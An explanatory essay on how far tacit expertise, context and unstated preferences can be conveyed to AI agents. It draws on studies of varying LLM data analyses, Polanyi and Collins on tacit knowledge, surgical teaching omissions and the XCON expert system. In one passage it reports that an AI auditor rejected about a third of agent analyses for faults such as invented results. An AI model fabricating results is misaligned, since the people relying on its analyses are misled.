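# Can human preferences and tacit expertise be specified to an AI system, and what does it cost to state the context in full?

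## What does it mean to specify expertise or a preference to an AI system?

A specification is whatever a person gives an AI system to show what it should produce, such as instructions, rules, examples, a marking scheme, or a numerical score to maximise. No specification of real work is complete. People rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but have not put into words, on preferences they have never stated, and on context, meaning the facts, conventions, history and aims that a task takes for granted and that change what counts as a good result. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), citing earlier work in linguistics, notes that leaving things unsaid is a common feature of human language. Between close colleagues this does little harm, because the listener can supply the rest. An AI system can supply some of it too, but it is unclear how much of the remainder a person can convey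 and how much work that would take.

Suppose a scientist has a year of water levels from six stream gauges. She passes the file to an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter) and types "clean this dataset and plot the result". Some gauges report in feet and others in metres, and the clocks are in two time zones. The agent has to decide which outliers to drop and which to keep because they are floods, whether to fill gaps, and whether duplicate rows are errors. For the plot, it has to choose between hourly and daily values and between a plain and a logarithmic axis, decide what the error bars should represent, and follow the journal's style for figures. It doesn't know whether it may overwrite the original file, what "the result" refers to, or that nobody in the lab has trusted gauge 4 since a student knocked it in March. The scientist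 could have settled most of these points in a few seconds each, but she did not think of them as questions.

Cui and Alexander (2026) tested something close to this task in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave six language models twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, and asked each model to merge the files, find the reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for every department and year, fit a regression and draw a plot. They worded the steps roughly as a manager would for a junior analyst, and ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the output) ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. The code was nearly always sound in form, but the numbers differed even between runs with identical settings, mostly because the models prepared the data differently. Some runs left out files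 or read the years differently. Different ways of breaking ties in a sort changed which record counted as a person's first appointment. Some runs kept rows with no department named and others dropped them, which changed the sample for the regression. Most runs matched the human analyst in finding no statistically significant relationship, but the slopes varied in size and sign, and a few runs could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

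That was one task, and the models wrote their code in one go, without being able to inspect intermediate results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used agents that could inspect them, and collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate but left the other choices to the agents. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Among the runs that passed, analyses of a set of American election surveys still disagreed about the direction of the effect. Human experts also disagreed in an earlier project the paper describes, in which 29 teams tested the same football data for referees' bias against dark-skinned players; 20 teams found significant evidence and 9 did not. So a good part of the disagreement comes from competent analysts making different, defensible choices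 about what the instructions left open, and a more capable analyst would still have to make those choices.

### Four kinds of missing context

Some of what the scientist left out is facts she could state immediately in a sentence each, such as that gauge 4 is unreliable after March or that the figure should be in metres. She omitted them because she forgot or because everyone around her already knew them.

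Other facts are too numerous to be worth stating. A flat battery caused the February gap, a site code changed two years ago, and one upstream farm pumps on Tuesdays. Each would take a moment to write down, but nobody writes them all down, partly because most will never matter and she cannot tell beforehand which will. Even people who study such choices fail to list them all. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions by a fixed list of analytic choices, about a third of 1,120 items fell outside the list. They give an example in which an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion.

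She also has skills she cannot describe. She can tell at a glance that a trace shows a loose cable when a newcomer would think it shows a storm. If asked why, she might say that the peak looks "too square", which is true but not enough for anyone else to make the same judgment. The philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins wrote about this kind of skill, which is what most people mean when they call expertise tacit.

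The last kind is a preference she has not yet formed. She may have no view on whether the one large flood should dominate the figure or sit in an inset until she sees a draft. If asked beforehand, she will give an answer, but she might withdraw it ten minutes later. Cui and Alexander defend their loose prompts on similar grounds, describing data analysis as "an interactive process of learning from data".

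Something can move from one of these kinds to another over time. If someone in the lab works out that cable faults jump by more than half a metre between two readings, part of the skill becomes a fact that they can state. If the scientist makes the same choice about insets in five papers in a row, her passing preference becomes a convention that she can write into a style sheet.

### The routes by which a person can convey it

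A rule ties a fixed condition to a fixed action, such as "delete any reading above five metres". Rules are predictable and violations are easy to spot, but rules fail in cases nobody foresaw, such as a record flood that produces a genuine reading above five metres. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses the same trade-off and generally favours explained reasons and judgement over strict rules, although this makes behaviour less predictable.

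Written instructions are looser and can include the reason for a request, such as "be wary of gauge 4 after March, because a student knocked it." General instructions were still hard to give to a learning machine in 2020, when *Reinforcement learning with human advice* observed that they required either a teacher with expert programming skills or a machine with a sophisticated grasp of natural language. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, and people now ordinarily direct agents in plain prose. One recent form is the skill file, a reusable text file that sets out how an agent should carry out a kind of task. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, presents such files as a way to make some of a scientist's tacit craft portable. But a skill file can only hold the part of the craft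 that somebody manages to write down, which does not yet include the glance at the loose cable.

The scientist can also convey what she wants by means other than description. In a demonstration, she cleans one month of data herself and hands over the before and after. In a comparison, she looks at two plots and picks one. In a correction, she changes part of the agent's own attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections by scope, since a demonstration usually covers a whole episode of work and a correction covers only a few steps. She can also answer the agent's questions, which saves her from having to think of the gaps herself but works only if the agent asks about the right ones. Finally, she can provide recordings of her ordinary work, such as screen captures, old notebooks and logs of past sessions with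 an agent. These take almost no extra effort to make, but they leave the most to interpretation because she was not trying to teach anybody and her reasons are mostly missing.

Several of these routes share a mathematical form, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out. The idea is to treat whatever the person does as a choice $c$ from a set of things she could have done. A function $\psi$ translates the choice into the behaviour it stands for, and a reward function $r$ scores that behaviour by how much she wants it. Her chance of making the choice is then

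$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random and the system can learn nothing from her. In a comparison the set holds two plots, and in a demonstration it holds every way she might have done the job. A sentence fits the scheme too, as one of the many things she could have said, standing for all the behaviours that satisfy it. The scheme remains in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends it to ratings and descriptions, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections together.

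The formula assumes that the system knows which options the person had and that $r$ already exists when she chooses. If her software let her delete a reading but not flag it, her deletions are weaker evidence of her preferences than they seem. If she forms a preference only on seeing the draft, choices she made before then can't reveal it.

### Language models, context windows and defaults

The agent in the example is a language model with tools attached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. They start with a network of adjustable connection strengths, called weights, and a very large collection of text. During pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. The resulting model can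 plausibly continue almost any passage. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the kinds of output that people prefer, often using a reward model, which is trained to predict those people's judgements. For mathematics and code, they reward answers that pass a program's check.

The weights now hold a great deal of hydrology but nothing about gauge 4. They do not change while the scientist is using the model, so anything particular to her lab has to enter through the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". The window holds her request, any files the agent has opened and the model's own output so far. Anthropic likens it to working memory. Anthropic's larger models take up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough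 for several novels, so there is usually room to mention a faulty gauge. But accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot, and the company advises its customers to choose carefully what goes in.

When neither the weights nor the context window settles a point, the model still produces an output, because nothing in the process of continuing a text forces it to stop at a missing fact. It continues in the way training has made probable, and this behaviour is its default. Some defaults are by-products of the training text. If most published scripts discard readings far from the mean, the agent's script may well do so too, even when those readings record floods. Developers choose other defaults on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells models to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable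 human being" would want, and to avoid trivial questions. OpenAI argues that working out the right behaviour from general principles each time would be impractical and would make the models less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference, and acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

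This approach is hard to argue with for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It helps least with idiosyncratic preferences, those particular to one person or group, because they can't be inferred from the average user. OpenAI gives the cautionary example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. To limit such damage, it wants models to state their assumptions, ask questions, and prefer reversible actions when a user's aims are unclear. For the stream data, that would mean working on a copy and listing the dropped rows.

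The safeguard works only if something flags the gap, and often nothing does. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment with underspecified versions of a standard set of short programming problems. With ten samples per problem, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. This limits a remedy that Cui and Alexander recommend, running an analysis many times and looking at the spread, because repetition exposes only the gaps that a model fills differently from run to run. If every run relies on gauge 4, ten runs will agree, and a reader could mistake their agreement for confidence.

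The scientist also cannot count on the model's defaults to suit her. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some out of the prompt. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance on these was more likely to degrade when the developer updated the model.

### Possible, affordable, followed

People who argue about whether expertise can be specified are often arguing about different questions. One is whether anyone could put the expertise or preference into a usable form at all. For gauge 4 the answer is clearly yes, for the loose cable it is uncertain, and for the unformed preference it is no, at least until she has seen a draft. OpenAI does not expect everything that matters about model behaviour to reduce to explicit rules. It adds that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is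 objective, as in mathematics, but that intelligence alone does not settle a trade-off between values. OpenAI is writing about ethics, but the point also applies to smaller matters. An agent could be an expert in hydrology and still not know whether this scientist would rather lose a real flood or keep a false one.

Even if a fact is true, relevant and possible to state, it may not be worth including in a prompt. The lab's hundreds of small facts can all be written down, but somebody has to spend time writing them and revising them when the site codes change again. Including everything can also make the model perform worse. In the experiments in *What Prompts Don't Say*, putting every requirement into a single prompt reduced performance because the models followed long and complex instructions less well.

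An AI system may also fail to follow instructions it has in writing. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how far OpenAI's models comply with the company's specification, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of its clauses. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with only a single haiku, and the user asks for three; the model complies only if it writes one. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise, and the prompts are simple and do not cover agentic work. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also one of the models tested and scored highest. Still, the models fell short on instructions that OpenAI trains them to follow. A lab's private notes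 on its gauges get no such training and can guide a model only through its context window.

The distinction matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose the finished plot includes gauge 4 for the whole year. If the scientist never mentioned the gauge, one more sentence would have fixed the problem, and the lab might reasonably ask how many other such sentences it is willing to write. If the warning was on page 30 of a file the agent had opened, adding more text could make the problem worse. If the bad readings came from a different gauge, with a fault she would have spotted by eye but could not have described in advance, no message she could have sent would have helped, and she needs to look at the data herself.

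## Why can experts not write down everything they know?

A scientist may recognise a loose cable on sight but be able to say only that the peak looks "too square". Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, considered this normal. His best-known sentence, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". The claim is ambiguous, because "cannot tell" might mean that nobody has asked, that nobody has yet worked out the answer, or that no answer in words would be enough. Someone writing instructions for an agent could quickly fix the first problem but not the last.

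### Polanyi on skills and faces

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with cycling and swimming. A cyclist must in some sense know the muscle movements that keep her upright, since she makes them reliably, but she can't list them and may have an entirely wrong theory of how she balances. Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to some things (focal awareness) and rely on their awareness of others to do so (subsidiary awareness). A batsman watches the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses the ball. Polanyi thought the two kinds of awareness exclude each other, so a performer who turns his full attention to the parts of a skill can no longer perform it.

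Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Any description of a friend's face also fits many strangers, yet nobody confuses the friend with them. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but Polanyi thought the result was useful only as one clue among others. He thought medical diagnosis and insect identification relied on the same kind of recognition, which is why students learn them by practising under a teacher as well as from books. The glance at the stream trace is another example.

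Polanyi argued that neither motion studies nor teaching shows that a skill can be put fully into words. Motion studies can identify what each muscle does, but a cyclist can ride before anyone has studied her, and a pupil who learned each movement separately would still have to find the knack of combining them. Teachers do pass on skills, but their instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to grasp what they mean. In Polanyi's view, the pupil discovers through this effort what the teacher could not tell.

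His experimental evidence supports the slogan less well than he suggests. In one experiment, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables gave the warning, they named the wrong ones. The experimenters could have told them the right ones in a sentence. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. Polanyi called such knowledge unspecifiable "in a stronger sense", yet the experimenters had recorded the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. In both cases, the subjects could not state what they knew, but somebody else with the right instruments could.

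Polanyi had already given a rule for staying upright on a bicycle in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In its simplest form, a rider moving at speed $v$ who leans at an angle $\theta$ must steer into a curve of radius $R$ such that

$$\frac{1}{R} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The more she leans, the tighter the curve has to be, and at twice the speed a curve a quarter as tight will do. Cyclists who have never seen the formula roughly comply with it, and it is hard to imagine anyone learning to cycle by reading it.

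### Does applying a rule need another rule?

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this gap between having a rule and using it was general. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick a relevant rule and see that it applies to the present case. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, that consultation would require another before it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever act. People must therefore be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule.

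An earlier version of the argument appears in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but insists that each rule of inference be written down as a further premise before it will draw the conclusion. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) cites this dialogue and makes a similar point about school algebra. A pupil has to know that $x$ means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, that a capital or italic X may mean something else, and that $x$ can have a different value in the next equation. The longer Collins made this list, the more it resembled a record of every past use of $x$, which would not tell the pupil how to interpret the next use.

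In their 2001 paper "Knowing How", Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammar as "she knows where to park", which plainly reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, the cyclist knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride. They argued that Ryle's regress never starts, because acting on a fact does not require considering it first. Someone who knows that turning the handle opens the door can show it by turning the handle while thinking about something else.

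An obvious worry is that a person watching a cyclist also knows that what she is doing is a way to ride, but may still fall off when trying it. Stanley and Williamson answer that the cyclist grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics have complained that this phrase labels the difference between the cyclist and the observer without explaining it.

The outcome of this debate matters less for writing expertise down than one might expect. Even if the cyclist knows a fact, the sentence that expresses it ("this is the way to do it") is useless on a page. If Ryle is right, it follows only that readers must bring some ability to any instruction, whether it is "delete the rows with no date" or a master craftsman's advice. The regress shows that no text is complete in itself, but it doesn't show how much a particular reader will lack.

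### Collins on what prevents people from telling

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied scientists at work since the early 1970s. In *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Kiesling quotes Collins's complaint that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is". Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from putting it into words.

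Collins calls knowledge somatic when the obstacle is the human body. His example is balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can write down the rule, but a rider cannot calculate fast enough to use it before she falls. Collins thinks she could balance by following instructions if she rode on an asteroid with hardly any gravity, where she would fall slowly.

Cycling through city traffic also takes what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. The cyclist has to judge what a driver's glance means and when it is acceptable to push in, and the answers vary between cities and change with people's habits. He holds that this knowledge belongs to a community and that individuals acquire it only by taking part in that community. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes Collins's main concern to be which kinds of knowledge people could in principle make wholly explicit,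 and Collins thinks collective knowledge is not one of them.

Relational tacit knowledge is more ordinary. It stays unsaid because of who is talking to whom and what each happens to know, and it might have come out in another conversation. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) had already described several ways this happens between laboratories. A lab may conceal its tricks, or a journal may have no room for them. There may also be what Collins calls mismatched salience, where an experimenter leaves something out because he doesn't realise the reader needs it, and the reader doesn't know enough to ask. Other things, such as how tight a clamp should be, have to be pointed at or felt.

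The 2010 book adds knowledge that people could put into words, but only with too much work. Collins calls it logistically demanding. The stream lab's flat battery, changed site code and Tuesday pumping are examples. Commoncog, a site about business expertise, concludes that some relational knowledge will stay tacit forever because there is too much of it. That may be right, but whether this knowledge stays tacit depends on how hard it is to record and search, which changes over time.

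A person can also have knowledge without knowing that she has it. Collins describes an experimenter who does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor who picks up the habit without either of them noticing. This case is harder for anyone writing instructions, because an expert with unlimited time and every wish to help would still leave the item out and honestly believe she had included everything important. Usually an outsider uncovers such knowledge, often after following the instructions and failing. As the field advances, some of it becomes ordinary fact that anyone can write down.

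### Copying a laser from published papers

Collins's first case was the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searches of grant applications and citations turned up no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his purpose because it was clear whether a copy worked.

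Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there. Visits often failed too, because the people who had working lasers did not fully understand them. In a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021), Collins described one cause of failure. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which does not show how long the wires should be, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead had too much inductance for the laser to work.

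The experts also passed on false requirements. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

How much this shows about the limits of writing depends on how hard the writers tried to include what readers needed. In the 2021 interview Collins recalled "very good information in the journals", but in his 1974 paper he described the early articles as claims to priority and little else. Someone at the originating laboratory told him that a published article never contains enough to let others repeat the work. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. So the authors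 had deliberately withheld some of what readers lacked. Collins does not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, which one American laboratory was trying to follow, although it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

### Measuring the quality factor of sapphire

The sapphire case is a fairer test, because the people involved wanted the transfer to succeed. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had got past about 50 million, and some Western groups doubted the Russian figures. Collins studied the case through fieldwork among gravitational-wave researchers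 and through observation and interviews at Glasgow University in the summer of 1999.

The measurement is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. But any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is. A clumsy experimenter therefore gets a low number without any sign that something went wrong.

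Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, but the group reached only about 20 million with it after trying 20 suspensions over three weeks. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, largely because they had watched him work. He returned with another crystal in the summer of 1999, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million. One member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

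Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to say once they had seen it. Checkhov pumped out the chamber for half as long before exploratory runs, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for learning, and he used a much shorter thread. The Russians' book had a drawing with a short thread, but readers could easily take it for a schematic. The book also described a fatty film, such as pork fat, as important where the thread touched the crystal, but gave no amount. One of the Glasgow experimenters told Collins that too much fat let the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some people's skin grease worked, and began recording in their notebooks whose they had used.

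They rated patience as the most important lesson. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins proposes that scientists publish a "second order measure of skill", stating how many months and runs the first success took and how many a typical measurement takes now. These figures would tell readers how long to persist before doubting the result or themselves, though they would not convey the skill itself.

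Personal contact clearly worked here, but it may not have been necessary. Collins notes that an Australian group briefly mentioned an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. His article also puts into words nearly everything he says Checkhov conveyed, so a physicist who read it before starting would probably be well ahead of where the Glasgow group stood in 1998. The article doesn't give the right amount of grease, but it does describe what goes wrong with too much or too little.

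### How much do surgeons leave out?

Collins's cases show that experts leave out things that matter, but not how much they leave out. Some medical education researchers have tried to count the omissions using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for drawing out the decisions behind a skilled performance.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as they taught colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to recall anything they had missed. An investigator then went through the films with the surgeons, asked about their decisions and used the answers to build checklists. The surgeons' teaching had left out much of what was on the checklists.

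| | Essential steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One of the decisions was how hard to push without causing harm. All three surgeons had reputations as outstanding teachers and knew that the researchers were recording them, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the gaps. Sullivan and colleagues attribute them to practice, which leads surgeons to stop noticing steps they once took deliberately.

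*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a master list of 46 steps. The three original surgeons left out 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps while teaching. When interviewed, they described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

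People often put the omission rate near 70%. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, apply that figure to decisions in complex tasks generally, and *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats it for medicine. The two surgical studies are roughly consistent with it, since the colonoscopy surgeons left out 65% of the decision points on average. But each study had only three teachers, and the 73% comes from a list of five decisions. The colonoscopy paper also gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others. These data support little more than the claim that experts left out over half of the decisions in two small studies of surgical teaching.

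The rate also depends on how the researchers compile the list. Flynn (2012) compared two interview methods. One produced 35 decision steps and the other 28, and the longer list took a third of the time to produce. An expert who named 14 of those steps would have omitted 60% by the first count and 50% by the second. Sullivan and colleagues found no established list of the decisions in a colonoscopy, so they relied on a single analyst and the same surgeons whose teaching they were scoring. They filmed each surgeon once and acknowledge that a harder case might have prompted fuller explanations.

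The studies can show that experts leave out much of what they could state, and that better questions recover some of it (with about 30 hours of work in the colonoscopy study). But the lists include only what a surgeon eventually said, so the studies cannot detect knowledge that no surgeon could put into words.

### Too much to write, or impossible to write?

In their essay *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicists Georgescu and Narayanamurti say that some knowledge is tacit only because nobody bothered to write it down, such as the reason for a design choice. They think another part can't be put into words, but add that this isn't firmly settled.

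Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that some expertise cannot be captured in if-then rules. He objects to Collins's account of cycling, on which the rules exist and people are merely too slow to use them. His own example is Cook Ding, the butcher in an ancient Chinese parable, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and several other things. These vary continuously, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng concludes that no number of if-then rules could capture such knowledge, because the rules are discrete.

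The argument doesn't establish that. Cheng lists seven variables. Suppose a manual distinguishes ten values of each. If every variable contributed separately, 70 entries would cover them all. Because the variables interact, the manual needs an entry for each of the $10^7$ (ten million) combinations, and finer distinctions would need more. The interaction is therefore a strong reason why the manual would be too long. Cheng says something close to this earlier in the paper, where he grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every branch but calls it impossible in practice.

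Knowledge can also be written down in forms other than if-then rules. The bicycle equation relates three continuous quantities in one short line. A language model, Cheng's main example of knowledge beyond rules, is a finite list of numbers in a file. Nobody can read that file and understand it, but Cheng's thesis is explicitly about rules that humans can read, and in that form it may well be true. However, what a human can read depends on time, memory and speed of calculation, which are the limits Collins described.

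Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, distinguish tacit knowledge that comes out in response to a new question from tacit knowledge that exists only while nobody is spelling it out. Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers, has the second kind. They model this kind with a computer memory that can either tolerate or repair clashes between its stored records. Tolerating the clashes produces a confidence score that ranks the paths to an answer. Repairing them all gives an exact trace of how the memory reached its answer, but destroys the score. This result is about one design of memory, and two of the four authors work for the company that sells it. Even here, Chuma and colleagues say that people can state the general law by which the score arises. Likewise, the pianist can't give a commentary while he plays, but somebody else can film his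 hands.

The philosopher Tim Thornton objects, in *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), that Collins blurs the difference between a process and a person's knowledge of it. The equation explains why the bicycle stays up, but it is not what the cyclist knows, so writing it down does not make her knowledge explicit. This objection seems philosophically right, and it weakens Collins's claim to have explained somatic knowledge. But someone who wants a machine to balance a bicycle needs only a description that produces the same behaviour, even if it differs from what the cyclist knows.

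Collective knowledge is more likely to be impossible to write down, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the number of variables. What counts as a convincing figure in hydrology changes while someone is writing the guide, and hydrologists settle new cases as they arise. Someone who belonged to the field would have to keep revising the written version. For that person, it would make little practical difference whether the task was called impossible or endless.

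Cheng's remaining argument is historical. He assumes that a complete set of readable rules could describe a language model. He notes that such a set would be an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from interviews with specialists) and that expert systems have proved weaker than language models, and he concludes that no such set can exist. But nobody has built an expert system with a complete set of rules, and by assumption it would match the model, so the failures of less complete systems are weak evidence against it. Cheng replies that the builders worked for decades and did not fail for lack of effort. They would have failed in the same way, though, if the rules were merely too numerous to write down in that time. To tell whether the rules were impossible to write or only too numerous, one would need to know how much of the specialists' skill the rules had captured when the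 builders stopped, and whether each additional rule was still improving the results.

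## What has it cost to write expertise down for machines?

Cheng takes the weakness of expert systems as evidence against readable rules. The builders of these systems kept unusually good records, counting the rules and sometimes noting how long the work took and how often the program was wrong. One program, built for a narrow industrial job, kept improving for as long as a company paid people to add rules, which suggests that the rules could be written, but that there were too many of them. Keeping the rules correct afterwards probably cost more than writing them.

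### From an interview to a rule

An expert system keeps its knowledge, a list of if-then rules, apart from the short general program that applies them, called the inference engine. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. A rule for the stream gauges in MYCIN's style would look like this:

> IF the water level changes by more than half a metre between two readings,
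> AND the next gauge upstream shows no such change,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the cable is loose.

To find out whether a cable is loose, the engine searches for rules with that conclusion and checks their conditions. If the data do not settle a condition, it looks for another rule that would, or asks the user. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, the expert's own estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors $c_1$ and $c_2$, the engine combines them as

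$$c = c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1)$$

so a second rule worth 0.5 would raise the total to 0.85. Nothing else in the program concerns water. If someone opened a sluice between the two gauges, the program will blame the cable unless another rule mentions sluices.

Knowledge engineers obtained such rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes their job as applying AI tools to problems that need an expert's knowledge. An engineer working with the hydrologist might show her a trace she had rejected, ask why, and hear that the peak looks "too square". He would ask what a storm would have looked like instead, and go through more traces with her until they settled on half a metre. Then he would run the rule on last year's data and show her the mistakes.

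Interviewing experts was slow, and this became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An inference engine could be reused, but each new problem needed its own interviews. *Learning Linear Causal Models* traces the idea of the bottleneck to Feigenbaum's paper and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) pointed out that the usual method assumed that the knowledge already existed and that some expert could articulate it. They could not rely on either assumption in their own work on methods for designing computer chips.

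### What XCON's rules cost

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of their computers, so most of the systems it shipped were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add any that the customer had forgotten, and draw up a layout of about 90 components. DEC had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system for it, first called R1 and later XCON. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the labour involved.

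He had a good start, because a DEC engineer had already divided the job into subtasks and lent him two configuration manuals. With these and some telephone calls, he wrote about 250 rules in three person-months, enough to configure simple orders. The rule he prints in English has eight conditions, including conditions on the type of module and the free slots in the cabinet. When all eight hold, the rule only starts a check for panel space.

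McDermott guessed that the program now had about half the knowledge it needed. To find the rest, he gave R1 more orders and showed the results to DEC's configuration experts. When an expert objected, the two of them worked out when R1's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. One objection usually led to several rules, because it reminded the expert of related problems. After five months R1 had about 750 rules. The special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Describing the 420 available components took another three person-months, since DEC had no single record of them.

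DEC then tested R1 on 50 real orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first, two hours on the second, and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which concerned details finer than DEC's human configurers normally specified. The whole effort had taken less than a person-year.

The rules then went on growing for years, at DEC's expense.

| When | Rules | State of the program |
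|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Configured simple orders |
| Autumn 1979 | about 750 | Made 12 mistakes in 50 real orders |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Handled all VAX-11 computers made in the United States, and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change |

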